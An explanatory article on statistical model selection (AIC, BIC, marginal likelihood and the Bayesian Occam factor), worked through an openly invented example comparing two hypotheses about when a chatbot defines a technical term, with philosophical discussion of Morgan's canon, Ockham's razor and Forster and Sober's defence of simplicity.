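# Do AIC, BIC and Bayesian Occam factors favour simpler explanations of AI behaviour?

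## How can a claim about what an AI system is doing be given a score?

Model selection is the branch of statistics that compares rival explanations of the same data. Its usual tools score each explanation by how closely it fits the data and how flexible it was to begin with. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a fitted explanation will predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the settings the explanation allows. The Occam factor is the part of that average that shrinks when the data rule out many of those settings. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes AIC, BIC and their relatives as attempts to balance fit against parsimony, which makes them the formal counterpart of the old advice to prefer simple theories.

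Such scores are useful to people who study AI systems because the same behaviour often has two very different explanations. Suppose a chatbot defines a technical term for one user but not for another. It may be tracking what each user knows, or it may be reacting to surface features of the message, such as a spelling mistake or a piece of jargon, without forming any estimate of the user. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a system which represents a user as more expert will write more complex language, using readability formulas based on features such as sentence length and the share of uncommon words. The question also matters in practice because novices need basic concepts explained in plain language, while experts expect jargon without an explanation, according to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026).

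### The AI system and the hypothesis about it

When an investigator scores an explanation of a large language model's behaviour, the parameters she counts are the open numbers in her own hypothesis, which she adjusts to fit that behaviour. She does not count the system's billions of weights, because training set them before she began and she leaves them fixed. A hypothesis with one parameter can describe a system with a trillion weights, and two people who watch the same system can propose different hypotheses, one with two parameters and the other with six. The hypothesis and the system are easy to confuse because statisticians usually call the hypothesis a "model", which is also the engineers' word for the AI system.

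A hypothesis in this sense is a family of probability distributions over what the system might do, with some values left open. Each open value is a free parameter, and k is the number of them. Dubova and colleagues give the example of an untested drug. The hypothesis that the drug has no effect leaves nothing open. If the hypothesis is instead that the drug may have an effect, in either direction and of any size, it leaves one value to estimate from the data and can fit far more possible results.

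Most claims about AI systems do not give probabilities to what the system will do. For example, "The chatbot notices when the user is a beginner" gives no probability to any reply until somebody adds how often a chatbot that noticed would offer a definition. Once the claim includes such rates, even as unknown parameters, the likelihood can be used to score it against data. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, define the likelihood as the probability that a hypothesis, with its parameters set to particular values, gives to the observed data.

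Suppose an AI system gives three replies, of which the first two contain a definition and the third does not, and let r be the unknown rate at which it gives definitions. If the replies are independent, the probability of this sequence is r × r × (1 − r). This is 0.125 when r is 0.5 and 0.081 when r is 0.9. It peaks at 0.148 when r is two thirds, the share of replies in the data that contain a definition. The method of maximum likelihood chooses this value of r, and lnL denotes the natural logarithm of the likelihood there. Taking logarithms turns long products of small probabilities into sums. For counts like these, lnL is never above zero, and a value nearer to zero means a better fit.

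Likelihood uses the same formula as probability, but with the data fixed and the rate r varying. For a fixed r, the probabilities of all possible data add up to one, but the likelihoods across values of r need not (here the area under the curve is a twelfth). So a likelihood of 0.148 at r = 2/3 does not mean there is a 14.8% chance that the rate is two thirds.

Stocco and colleagues wrote a primer for users of ACT-R, a computer framework that simulates human thinking with memories and if-then rules. They point out that the rules are not parameters, although they shape the simulated behaviour as much as anything does. The parameters are only the adjustable quantities in the equations, such as how fast a memory decays or how noisy a choice is. In ACT-R and elsewhere, a hypothesis can therefore attribute a lot of machinery to a mind and still have a small parameter count k.

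### Morgan's canon and Ockham's razor

Researchers who study animal minds have argued for more than a century over when to explain behaviour by thought and when by something less sophisticated, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) urges cognitive scientists interested in AI to learn from them. Their most famous rule, which soon became known as Morgan's canon, comes from the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan wrote that we may not attribute an action to a higher psychical faculty if one lower on the psychological scale can explain it. In a later edition he replaced "faculties" with "processes" and added that the canon allows the higher interpretation where independent evidence already shows that the animal has such higher processes.

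In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick describes Morgan's example of a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. The dog might understand how the latch works, or it might have found the movement by trial and error and linked it with getting out. Fitzpatrick says that present-day users of the canon rank reflexes and basic conditioning lowest, means-end reasoning higher, and reasoning about one's own or another's mental states higher still. On this scale, a chatbot that represents what its user knows would rank well above one that only links cues to responses.

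Ockham's razor is an older and more general principle, named after the medieval philosopher who held that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Psychologists soon began to treat Morgan's canon as a special case of it. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, an encyclopedia entry that collects and corrects these readings, finds the first in 1896, two years after Morgan's book. By 1908 Margaret Washburn was describing the canon as advice to take the simpler interpretation when in doubt, and a 1947 psychological dictionary defined it as a restatement of Ockham. Thomas counted 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 that presented the canon as a rule of parsimony. This reading has persisted despite the corrections. Fitzpatrick quotes a 2010 article that treats the canon and the razor as two names for one principle, and Halina (2026), in an entry also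 called *Morgan's Canon*, reports that the parsimony reading is still dominant.

Morgan had rejected this appeal to simplicity on the page after he stated his canon. He imagined a critic objecting that the canon makes us ignore the simplest explanation, since it is often simpler to suppose that an animal reasoned its way to a result than to explain the result by a complicated history of practical experience. Morgan agreed that reasoning often seems the simpler explanation, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden rift in the earth's crust, he pointed out, would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than long ages of erosion by a stream. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) reconstruct his own argument for the canon as an evolutionary one.

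### Two senses of "simple"

Morgan added that explaining an animal's behaviour by intellect is simple only if one first assumes that the animal has a correspondingly complex mind. So "simple" can describe the explanation, which in statistics usually means that it has few adjustable parameters, or it can mean that the process inside the animal or AI system is a low-level one.

Philosophers have long distinguished simplicity of theory from simplicity of world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry notes that more of one typically means less of the other. In its example, astronomers posited an extra planet, Neptune, which nobody could then observe. This added a body to their picture of the solar system but let them account for disturbances in the orbits of the known planets without complicating the laws of motion.

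Dubova and colleagues make a similar distinction within scientific practice. In their terms, a hypothesis has parsimony by constraints when it can accommodate only a narrow range of data, and parsimony by components when it contains few causes or mechanisms. The two often go together because an extra component tends to add an adjustable number. But a hypothesis with many components can still accommodate only a narrow range of data if the extra components leave nothing to adjust. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, posits many theoretical components and still makes extremely precise predictions.

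Morgan's canon differs slightly even from a preference for few components. Thomas cites an anonymous referee's suggestion from the 1990s that the canon concerns how complex the processes are, whereas parsimony concerns how many are needed. Explaining behaviour by a single capacity to work out what somebody else can see takes fewer processes than explaining it by twenty separate reflexes, but that single process is higher-level.

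In the similar argument over whether chimpanzees can read minds, both sides can claim parsimony because they count different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on Ockham's razor, describes experiments in which a human took food away on seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees switched to approaches that the human could not detect. Sceptics answer that the chimpanzees need only have learned which human behaviour goes with losing food, so there is no need to credit them with beliefs about what the human sees. Defenders of mind-reading reply that the sceptics need a new behavioural rule for each experiment, whereas a single capacity would explain them all.

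### An invented example

A chatbot version of the dispute, with invented numbers, can be small enough to score by hand. Suppose an experimenter asks a language model about a technical term and counts the replies that include a definition. She uses six kinds of message, each with one surface cue, and collects 50 replies to each. Three of the cues suggest that the user is a novice, and three suggest an expert. Here are three ways the counts might come out.

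| Cue in the user's message | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice: says they are new to the field | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| Novice: misspells the term | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Novice: asks for plain words | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Expert: uses related jargon | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Expert: cites a research paper | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| Expert: mentions a job in the field | 11 | 13 | 14 |

On the cue-list hypothesis, the system has a separate link from each cue to its response, each with its own rate of giving definitions, so there are six free parameters. On the user-knowledge hypothesis, the system represents whether the user knows the term and has one rate for users who do not and another for users who do, so there are two. The experimenter sorted the cues into novice and expert before she saw any replies, so the sorting adds no parameter. The cue list is the lower-level hypothesis but has more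 parameters, so the two senses of "simple" favour different hypotheses.

Take the first cell of outcome A, with 44 definitions in 50 replies. Under the cue list the best rate for this cue is 44/50, or 0.88. The probability of the exact run of replies is then 0.88 multiplied by itself 44 times and by 0.12 six times, roughly one in 93 million. In logarithms:

44 × ln 0.88 + 6 × ln 0.12 = −5.625 − 12.722 ≈ −18.35

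The user-knowledge hypothesis must use one rate for all three novice cues. Its best choice is the pooled share, 130 of 150 or about 0.867, and the same sum then gives −18.39. The cue list gains 0.04 here, next to nothing. The jargon cell of outcome C is another matter. With 4 definitions in 50, the cue list scores −13.94, while the user-knowledge hypothesis, tied to the pooled expert rate of 39 in 150, scores −19.24. (One could also multiply in the number of orders in which the definitions might have fallen, but that factor is the same for both hypotheses and drops out of the comparison.)

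Adding up all six cells gives the maximum log-likelihoods:

| Hypothesis | k | lnL, outcome A | lnL, outcome B | lnL, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-knowledge | 2 | −144.86 | −144.86 | −144.86 |
| Cue-list | 6 | −143.41 | −139.35 | −126.98 |
| Advantage of the cue list | | 1.45 | 5.51 | 17.88 |

The user-knowledge figure is the same in every outcome because it depends only on the totals, which are always 130 of 150 and 39 of 150.

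The cue list fits better each time because the user-knowledge hypothesis is a special case of it, in which the three novice rates are equal and so are the three expert rates. Statisticians call the smaller hypothesis nested in the larger one. At its best setting, the larger hypothesis can always match the smaller, and it fits a little better whenever the counts differ within a group, which chance alone nearly always ensures. If the system really had a single novice rate of 0.867, the count for each novice cue would still typically differ from 43 by two or three replies. Every count in outcome A is within that ordinary variation, or the slightly wider variation for experts. In outcome C, the misspelling cue falls more than eight replies short.

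Fitting parameters to this kind of chance scatter is called overfitting, and it makes predictions for the next batch of replies worse. In the extreme case, a hypothesis with 300 parameters, one for each reply, could give every observed reply a probability of one and reach a perfect lnL of zero, but it would be no help in predicting reply 301.

But extra parameters can also be justified. A hypothesis that the system ignores who is asking needs only one rate for all 300 replies, and its best lnL is −205.53. Using separate rates for novices and experts adds one parameter and raises the best lnL by more than 60. Going from two rates to six adds four more parameters and raises it by 1.45, 5.51 or 17.88, depending on the outcome. How much better must the cue list fit to justify those four parameters?

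## Why should a hypothesis with fewer parameters predict better?

If the aim is to predict new replies, the cue list must raise the log-likelihood by more than 4, one unit for each of its four extra parameters. This penalty comes from a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (1973). The proof does not assume that nature is simple or that simple hypotheses are more often true.

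### What AIC estimates

Akaike's target is how well a hypothesis would fit new data from the same source after the old data have set its parameters. For the chatbot, the experimenter would collect 300 replies, choose the best-fitting rates and freeze them. She would then send the same six kinds of message again, collect another 300 replies and work out their log-likelihood under the frozen rates. If she repeated the whole procedure many times, with fresh old and new data each time, the average result would be the predictive accuracy of the hypothesis. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, write it as

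A(M) = E<sub>y</sub> E<sub>x</sub> [ln g(x | θ̂(y))]

Here y is the old data, θ̂(y) is the parameter values that fit y best, x is the new data, and g is the probability that the fitted hypothesis gives to x. Both averages (the two E's) are over the data that the real system would produce. Maximising A(M) is the same as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler distance between the fitted hypothesis and the truth. This distance is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

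The experimenter cannot calculate this average because she has only one set of replies and does not know the true rates. AIC estimates it from that set.

### Half a unit gained and half a unit lost

Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, works through the result for a tossed coin, and the same mathematics applies to a chatbot that either gives a definition or does not. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 42 times in 100 tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.42, which has a higher log-likelihood on the tosses used to choose it (−68.03) than the true chance of 0.5 (−69.31). If the next 100 tosses give 55 heads, the log-likelihood is −72.23 for 0.42 and still −69.31 for 0.5.

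The average size of this effect is easy to find. Let p be the true chance of heads, n the number of tosses and d the error in the fitted chance. On new data, the fitted value falls short of the true one by an expected log-likelihood of about

n d² / 2p(1 − p)

The error d varies from one set of tosses to the next, and the average of d² is p(1 − p)/n. Substituting this for d² cancels n and p and leaves exactly one half. More tosses bring the fitted value closer to the truth, but an error of a given size then does more total harm to the predictions, because it applies to more tosses.

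On the old data, the same expression gives the amount by which the fitted value's log-likelihood exceeds the true value's, so this excess also averages one half. On new data, the fitted value's expected log-likelihood is about half a unit lower than the true value's. The experimenter therefore subtracts one from the log-likelihood she observes to estimate the fitted value's expected log-likelihood on new data.

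Norton extends this to d parameters by dividing the tosses into d batches, each with its own chance of heads. The cue list has this form, with six batches of 50 replies. The correction is one unit per batch, so a hypothesis with k parameters has an estimated predictive accuracy of lnL − k. Akaike multiplied this by −2, which gives AIC = −2 lnL + 2k and makes lower scores better. The factor of two doesn't affect the ranking.

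AIC penalises a parameter that captures a real difference as much as a superfluous one, and adding either improves the score if it improves the fit by more than one unit. In Norton's example, the hypothesis that the coin is fair has no free parameter, and it scores better when 100 tosses give between 43 and 57 heads. Outside that range, the hypothesis that leaves the chance of heads open scores better. A fair coin gives a result outside that range in about 13% of such runs, so AIC sometimes keeps an unnecessary parameter.

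### What the theorem assumes

The new data must come from the same source as the old. For the chatbot, this means the same system with the same settings, answering the same six kinds of message in the same proportions.

The sample must also be large enough for the errors in the fitted values to roughly follow a bell curve. Fifty replies per cue is usually enough, although the approximation is less accurate for a cell with 49 definitions out of 50, because only one reply lacked a definition. A common small-sample version of AIC adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the score. With 300 replies, this adds 0.29 for the cue list and 0.04 for the user-knowledge hypothesis, too little to affect any of the comparisons here.

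The hypothesis must be regular, which roughly means that the likelihood has one smooth peak away from the edges of the permitted range. It must also be identifiable, which means that the data can determine a unique best value for each parameter. Suppose someone splits the rate for novices into the chance that the system notices a novice and the chance that it then offers a definition. We can estimate only the product of the two from the replies, so the likelihood is equally high for many pairs of values and the extra parameter adds no flexibility.

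Norton stresses a further assumption, that the true distribution belongs to the family being tested, though the experimenter need not know which member it is. If the candidate families have no members in common, the assumption can hold for at most one of them, and Norton refers to a version of the criterion with additional terms for such cases. The simple correction is still a good approximation when the best member of the family is close to the truth.

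### The scores for the chatbot

AIC gives the following scores in the running example, calculated from unrounded log-likelihoods. The one-rate hypothesis is included for comparison.

| Hypothesis | k | AIC, outcome A | AIC, outcome B | AIC, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everybody | 1 | 413.06 | 413.06 | 413.06 |
| User-knowledge | 2 | 293.72 | 293.72 | 293.72 |
| Cue-list | 6 | 298.83 | 290.69 | 265.97 |

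The user-knowledge hypothesis scores better in outcome A, and the cue list scores better in B and C. In A, the cue list's advantage in lnL is less than 2 units, the average gain from adding four superfluous parameters. In B and C, its advantage exceeds the 4 units it needs to score better.

Half the difference between two AIC scores estimates the difference in log-likelihood on 300 new replies. In outcome B this is about 1.5 in favour of the cue list, so the fitted cue list would typically give the new replies about four and a half times the probability that the fitted user-knowledge hypothesis does. That is a small difference for 300 replies. In outcome C the ratio is about a million.

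### Forster and Sober's defence of simplicity

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's theorem into the philosophy of science in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories...* (1994). The paper argues that data can support a choice about what form a curve should take, if the aim is predictive accuracy. Suppose someone measures the length of a metal bar at several temperatures. A very bumpy curve can pass through every point, but scientists often choose a smooth one that misses most of them slightly. The traditional view was that scientists had to base this choice on prior probabilities, a background theory or simplicity itself, because the data could not settle it.

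The family of straight lines, y = a + bx, is nested in the family of parabolas, y = a + bx + cx². When measurement errors follow a bell curve of known variance, AIC favours the parabolas only if the best-fitting one reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than twice that variance. AIC uses the number of parameters as evidence of how much of the fit is due to chance. Once AIC has picked a family, its best-fitting member is used to make predictions.

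A line's simplicity can hardly make it more likely to be true than a parabola, because every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient, c, of zero. "The curve is a line" can therefore never be more probable than "the curve is a parabola", whatever the data. The same goes for user-knowledge and the cue list. Forster and Sober raised this as an objection to Bayesians, who rank hypotheses by their probability. A Bayesian can respond by comparing lines with strictly curved parabolas, so that neither family contains the other. Fatollahi and Alishahi report that Forster and Sober thought this changed the question, which was why scientists prefer lines to parabolas in the ordinary sense. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend the Bayesian approach in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest message that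 could encode a theory together with the data, and argue that this works well on many problems where AIC does not.

Aiming at prediction also explains why scientists often decline to reject hypotheses they know to be false, as Sober (2002) observes in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*. The user-knowledge hypothesis is almost certainly false if read strictly, because it requires three different cues to produce exactly the same rate of definitions. Suppose the true rates for the novice cues are 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. Pooling them ignores real differences, but over 50 new replies to each cue this lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.04 units. The added error from estimating three rates instead of one lowers it by a full unit, because with 50 replies each separate estimate is typically wrong by about five percentage points. The false hypothesis therefore predicts better,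 and would continue to do so until the experimenter had about 1,100 replies for each cue, when the separate estimates would be accurate enough to match it.

Norton thinks that defending AIC in terms of prediction understates its value, because the quantity it estimates is highest at the true distribution, and the truth is sometimes all we want to know. For example, an archaeologist who maps bone fragments to learn whether they came from one source or two may have no more fragments to predict. But Norton's point holds only for single distributions with no parameters to estimate. When families have parameters to fit, one that contains the truth can predict worse than one that doesn't, as the three novice rates show. AIC will then tend to favour the false family, so the archaeologist should be more cautious with it than Norton suggests.

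Forster and Sober also use the theorem to explain why unified theories are attractive. One of their examples compares Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy with that of Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, each planet's path includes a component that is synchronised with the Sun's yearly motion, and this component has to be specified separately for every planet. Copernicus explained all of these components by the Earth's own motion. If one adjustable quantity replaces several, the unified theory has fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting.

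The user-knowledge hypothesis is unified in this sense. It requires the rates within each group to be equal, so it has four fewer parameters than the cue list and an AIC penalty 8 points lower. If the hypothesis instead allowed each cue to affect the system's representation of what the user knows to a different and unknown degree, it would need at least as many parameters as the cue list. Its penalty would then be no lower, even though it still appealed to a single underlying capacity.

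An ad hoc addition is the opposite of unification, because it adds a parameter to fit one awkward result. Suppose the defender of user-knowledge makes an exception for misspelled terms and gives them their own rate. In outcome A the exception raises lnL by only 0.68, so AIC gets slightly worse, rising from 293.72 to 294.36. In outcome C it raises lnL by 8.51 and AIC falls to 278.71, although the full cue list still does better at 265.97. Akaike's theorem is therefore no reason to reject every ad hoc addition, since an extra parameter improves AIC whenever it raises lnL by more than 1. However, the defender chose the exception after seeing which cue fitted badly, and AIC does not correct for that choice.

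### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober themselves described an extreme form of this trick. Here, it would mean taking the cue list's best-fitting rates in outcome A (0.88, 0.82, 0.90, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.22) and proposing a new hypothesis that the rates are exactly these. This hypothesis has only one member and no free parameters. It has the same lnL as the cue list, so its AIC is 286.83, twelve points better than the cue list and nearly seven better than user-knowledge. But it makes the same predictions as the fitted cue list, so it can do no better on new replies. Anyone who could freely add such hypotheses would always end up with the closest fit available, and the penalty for complexity would have no effect.

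The six numbers that somebody adjusted to build the new hypothesis don't count as its parameters, because k measures the size of the family, and a family with a single member has nothing to adjust. Fatollahi and Alishahi therefore insist that a solution must explain why Akaike's theorem gives a bad estimate here.

Forster and Sober answered with an analogy. Someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale that is as likely to read too high as too low, then tosses a coin and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. This procedure still gives the right answer on average. But if the scale reads 7 kg and the coin lands heads, we know that the result of 17 kg is too high. They call such an estimate epistemically biased, because we know something that makes this result suspect even though the method is right on average. In their analysis, part of the error in an AIC score depends on where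 the hypothesis lies relative to the truth and to the best-fitting distribution. When a small family is very close to the best fit, that part of the error tends to be large and to make the hypothesis look more accurate than it is.

Fatollahi and Alishahi agree that such a score is misleadingly good, but they think this diagnosis could also count against hypotheses that deserve their scores. Suppose a theory had specified all six rates before the experiment, and the observed shares then matched them. This hypothesis would also have one member and an excellent score, but the score would be strong evidence for it. They argue that the two cases differ in what would have happened if the data had been different. The theory's rates would have stayed the same and might have fit badly, whereas the experimenter who copies her data would have copied the new numbers.

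They tested this with simulated measurements scattered around a known curve. When they built a new one-member hypothesis from the best cubic curve for each data set, its score overstated its predictive accuracy by an average of 4.00 units of log-likelihood, one for each parameter of the cubic. They also fixed a single curve in advance, close to the true one, and looked at the data sets where the best cubic happened to land near it. In those data sets, the fixed curve's score overstated its predictive accuracy by an average of only 0.43 units. The fixed curve led the cubic family by 3.22 units, or 2.79 after subtracting that overstatement.

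They draw a general rule from this, the independent motivation requirement. AIC and BIC are reliable only when there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each hypothesis. An investigator who has such a reason may fix a parameter without a penalty. For example, the experimenter could take her six rates from an earlier study of the same chatbot. She could also build a hypothesis from the present replies, as long as she then scores it on a fresh batch.

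The requirement also rules out trying too many hypotheses. Even if each AIC score is right on average, the best of a large number will tend to be too good, because it is the best partly by chance. In the running example, the experimenter sorted the cues into novice and expert beforehand. She could instead have tried all 31 ways to sort six cues into two groups and kept the one that scored best. If the system ignored every cue, a split chosen in advance would raise lnL by half a unit on average, while the best of the 31 would raise it by roughly one and a half units or more. AIC's penalty for the second rate is only one unit, so she would often conclude that the system distinguished two kinds of user when it did not.

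This answers the subfamily problem, but it weakens the claim that we can use data to choose the form of a curve. We can use data to choose among candidates, but we need reasons other than the data for admitting those candidates.

### Does the count depend on the description?

Another objection uses Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if first observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first seen after that date. De Vito (1997), in *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution*, argues that Forster and Sober face the same difficulty. He says their method can choose among hypotheses only after somebody has chosen how to conceptualise the world, and that it doesn't help with that choice. He calls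 this the world-fitting problem.

Part of the objection is that the number of adjustable parameters depends on the language used to describe a curve. Forster replied in 1999 that it does not, because Akaike's theorem uses the dimension of the family, meaning the number of independent directions in which its members can vary. Suppose we replace the height y with z = y − x². The straight lines y = a + bx then become the parabolas z = a + bx − x², but the family still has only two adjustable numbers, a and b, and AIC's penalty is still for two parameters. Similarly, the experimenter could describe user-knowledge by the average of its two rates and the gap between them, and the family, lnL and AIC would stay the same.

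Forster's reply defeats the charge that the parameter count is arbitrary, but it leaves Goodman's riddle unsolved. On a "gruesome" version of user-knowledge, the system gives definitions mostly to novices until the experiment ends and mostly to experts from then on. This version has two rates and fits the 300 replies exactly as well as the ordinary one, so its AIC is also 293.72, but its predictions for the following day are the opposite. The theorem can't be used to choose between them because it rests on the assumption that new replies come from the same source as the old, and what counts as the same source differs between the two hypotheses. An experimenter should surely dismiss the gruesome version, but she has to do so on grounds other than its score. De Vito is right to this extent, though any method that relies only on fit and parameter counts would have the same limitation.

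### Norton's background facts

Norton argues that no general principle favours parsimony, and that when scientists appeal to simplicity they are relying on facts about the case in front of them. Suppose a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three successive days. We conclude that it comes at about noon, even though a repeating cycle of those three times would fit the data perfectly. On Norton's account, we do so because we know that buses run to a schedule and that traffic makes them a few minutes early or late.

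He makes the same claim about AIC. It is derived by seeking the best average performance under assumptions about how the data arose. The derivation produces a correction equal to the number of parameters, which readers who like simplicity then interpret as a reward for being simple. To show how little the formula measures, he fixes one parameter of a two-parameter hypothesis at its best-fitting value and scores the result as a one-parameter hypothesis, which gets a better score even though nothing has become simpler.

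The running example supports him. Suppose a fault in the logging software had recorded every reply twice, so that the 50 replies to each cue were really 25. Chance scatter would then be larger than the formula assumes. Each unnecessary parameter would gain a whole unit on the old data and lose a whole unit on the new, so the right correction would be two units per parameter instead of one. In outcome B the cue list would then need to gain more than 8 units to win, and it gains only 5.51, so the user-knowledge hypothesis would come out ahead. A change in the facts about the replies would have reversed the verdict, even though both hypotheses would be exactly as simple as before.

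None of this contradicts the core of Forster and Sober's defence, since they do not treat simplicity as a mark of truth either. Norton accepts the lesson for noisy data but thinks they were too quick to apply it to Copernicus and Ptolemy, because the appeal to simplicity in that dispute did not essentially depend on random error. His caution is reasonable. Ancient and Renaissance astronomers did make errors of observation, so a system with more adjustable quantities had more room to fit them, but it would take a calculation to show that this mattered to the choice between the two systems, and pointing out that one theory is more unified does not provide one. The chatbot experiment is much closer to Norton's coin, because the replies vary by chance and the experimenter can count them.

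## How do marginal likelihood and BIC penalise flexibility, and when do they disagree with AIC?

A Bayesian scores a hypothesis by its marginal likelihood, the probability that it gave to the data before anyone used them to set its parameters. AIC takes the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and corrects it afterwards. The marginal likelihood averages over all the values that the hypothesis allows. The weights in this average come from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value was beforehand. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write it as

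P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | θ, H) π(θ | H) dθ

Here D is the data, H the hypothesis, θ its parameters and π the prior. Flexible hypotheses tend to score lower under this formula, even though it has no term that counts parameters.

### Where the penalty comes from

Take again the AI system that gives three replies, two of them with a definition. One hypothesis fixes the rate of definitions at one half. Another allows any rate from 0 to 1 and treats them all as equally plausible beforehand. They give these probabilities to the possible counts:

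| Definitions in three replies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fixed at one half | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Any rate from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With two definitions, the free-rate hypothesis fits better at its best setting, two thirds. Its average is still lower because it also allows rates such as 0.1, which make two definitions very unlikely. The probabilities in each row must add up to one, so a hypothesis that allows more kinds of behaviour must give less probability to some of them.

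MacKay drew this in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) as two curves over the possible data sets, a tall, narrow one for a simple hypothesis and a low, wide one for a flexible hypothesis. If the data fall under the tall part, the simple hypothesis wins without an added penalty. In *A Note on the Evidence and Bayesian Occam's Razor* (2005), Murray and Ghahramani calculated the curves for a small problem in which each hypothesis predicts how a set of points divides into two classes. One hypothesis treats every division as equally likely, and it beats the others on a division that no sharp straight boundary fits well. It has no adjustable parameters, but it spreads its probability as widely as possible. So the number of parameters is only one of the things that affect how concentrated a hypothesis's predictions are.

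### The Occam factor

MacKay separates the marginal likelihood into a part for fit and a part for flexibility. When the likelihood has a single narrow peak, the area under it is roughly its height times its width. For one parameter with a flat prior, this gives

marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The posterior is the distribution of plausible parameter values after seeing the data. The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, and it shrinks as the data rule out more of the values that the hypothesis allowed.

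The novice cue, for example, produced 44 definitions in 50 replies, so the standard error of the fitted rate is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50), or about 0.046. A bell curve has the same area as a rectangle of equal height whose width is about 2.5 standard errors, which makes the posterior width 0.115. The prior ran from 0 to 1, so dividing by its width gives an Occam factor of 0.115, which matches the exact calculation to three decimal places. On MacKay's reading, the hypothesis began as about nine distinguishable sub-hypotheses, each covering a narrow band of rates, and the data ruled out all but one.

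The Occam factors for separate parameters multiply. In outcome A, their product is about 1/160 for the user-knowledge hypothesis and 1/170,000 for the cue list. At its best setting, the cue list makes the replies about four times as probable as the user-knowledge hypothesis does, but its Occam factor is more than a thousand times smaller, so its marginal likelihood is about 250 times lower.

### Bayes factors for the chatbot

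With flat priors on the rates, the experimenter does not need the approximation. For x definitions in N replies, the average likelihood is exactly

1 / [(N + 1) × C(N, x)]

where C(N, x) is the number of ways to choose x replies out of N. For the cue with 44 definitions this is about one in 810 million, compared with one in 93 million at the best-fitting rate. She multiplies one such term for each rate in the hypothesis.

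| Log marginal likelihood | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everybody | −208.17 | −208.17 | −208.17 |
| User-knowledge | −149.94 | −149.94 | −149.94 |
| Cue-list | −155.47 | −151.62 | −140.05 |
| Bayes factor | about 250 for user-knowledge | about 5 for user-knowledge | about 20,000 for cue list |

The Bayes factor in the last row is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods. Multiplying it by the hypotheses' relative probability before the data gives their relative probability after. Someone who initially thought the cue list five times as probable as user-knowledge would therefore consider the two about equally probable after outcome B. Kass and Raftery suggest a rough scale on which a factor below 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong and anything higher is very strong.

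The cue list gives all three outcomes the same probability. With flat and independent priors, every count from 0 to 50 is equally likely for each cue, so all 17.6 billion possible tables of six counts are equally likely, including those in which the chatbot explains terms only to experts. The user-knowledge hypothesis gives outcome A a probability of one in 70 million, outcome B one in 3.3 billion and outcome C one in 350 trillion. The marginal likelihood favours the cue list in C because the user-knowledge hypothesis gives those counts a much lower probability than the cue list does.

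Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also measure support for the more restrictive hypothesis. Kass and Raftery describe a basketball example with the same structure as the chatbot. Over 44 games in the 1986–87 season, Larry Bird's shooting percentage varied from 21% to 92%. This was too little variation to reject the hypothesis of a constant success rate, which fitted fairly well. But that could mean either that the rate really was constant or that 44 games were too few to tell. A Bayes factor comparing a constant rate with one that varies from game to game can distinguish these possibilities.

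### From the Occam factor to BIC

For many hypotheses the average has no exact formula. Laplace's method replaces the peak of the likelihood with a bell curve of the same height and curvature, whose area is easy to calculate. In logarithms, the result is

ln P(D | H) ≈ lnL + ln π(θ̂) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |I|

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting set of values, and |I| measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. The curvature grows in proportion to the number of observations n, so ln |I| is k ln n plus a constant. Keeping only the terms that grow with n leaves lnL − (k/2) ln n. Multiplying by −2 gives BIC = −2 lnL + k ln n.

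The ln n term appears because the posterior narrows as n grows. The error in each parameter's estimate is proportional to 1/√n, so each parameter contributes an Occam factor proportional to 1/√n, whose logarithm is −½ ln n plus a constant.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proved the result for independent observations from a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. He compares hypotheses that are linear restrictions within such a class. User-knowledge is one of these when it sets some of the cue list's rates equal. The proof holds for any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability and has a density that is bounded and stays above zero around each possible parameter value. The terms he left out stay bounded as n grows, unlike the ones he kept.

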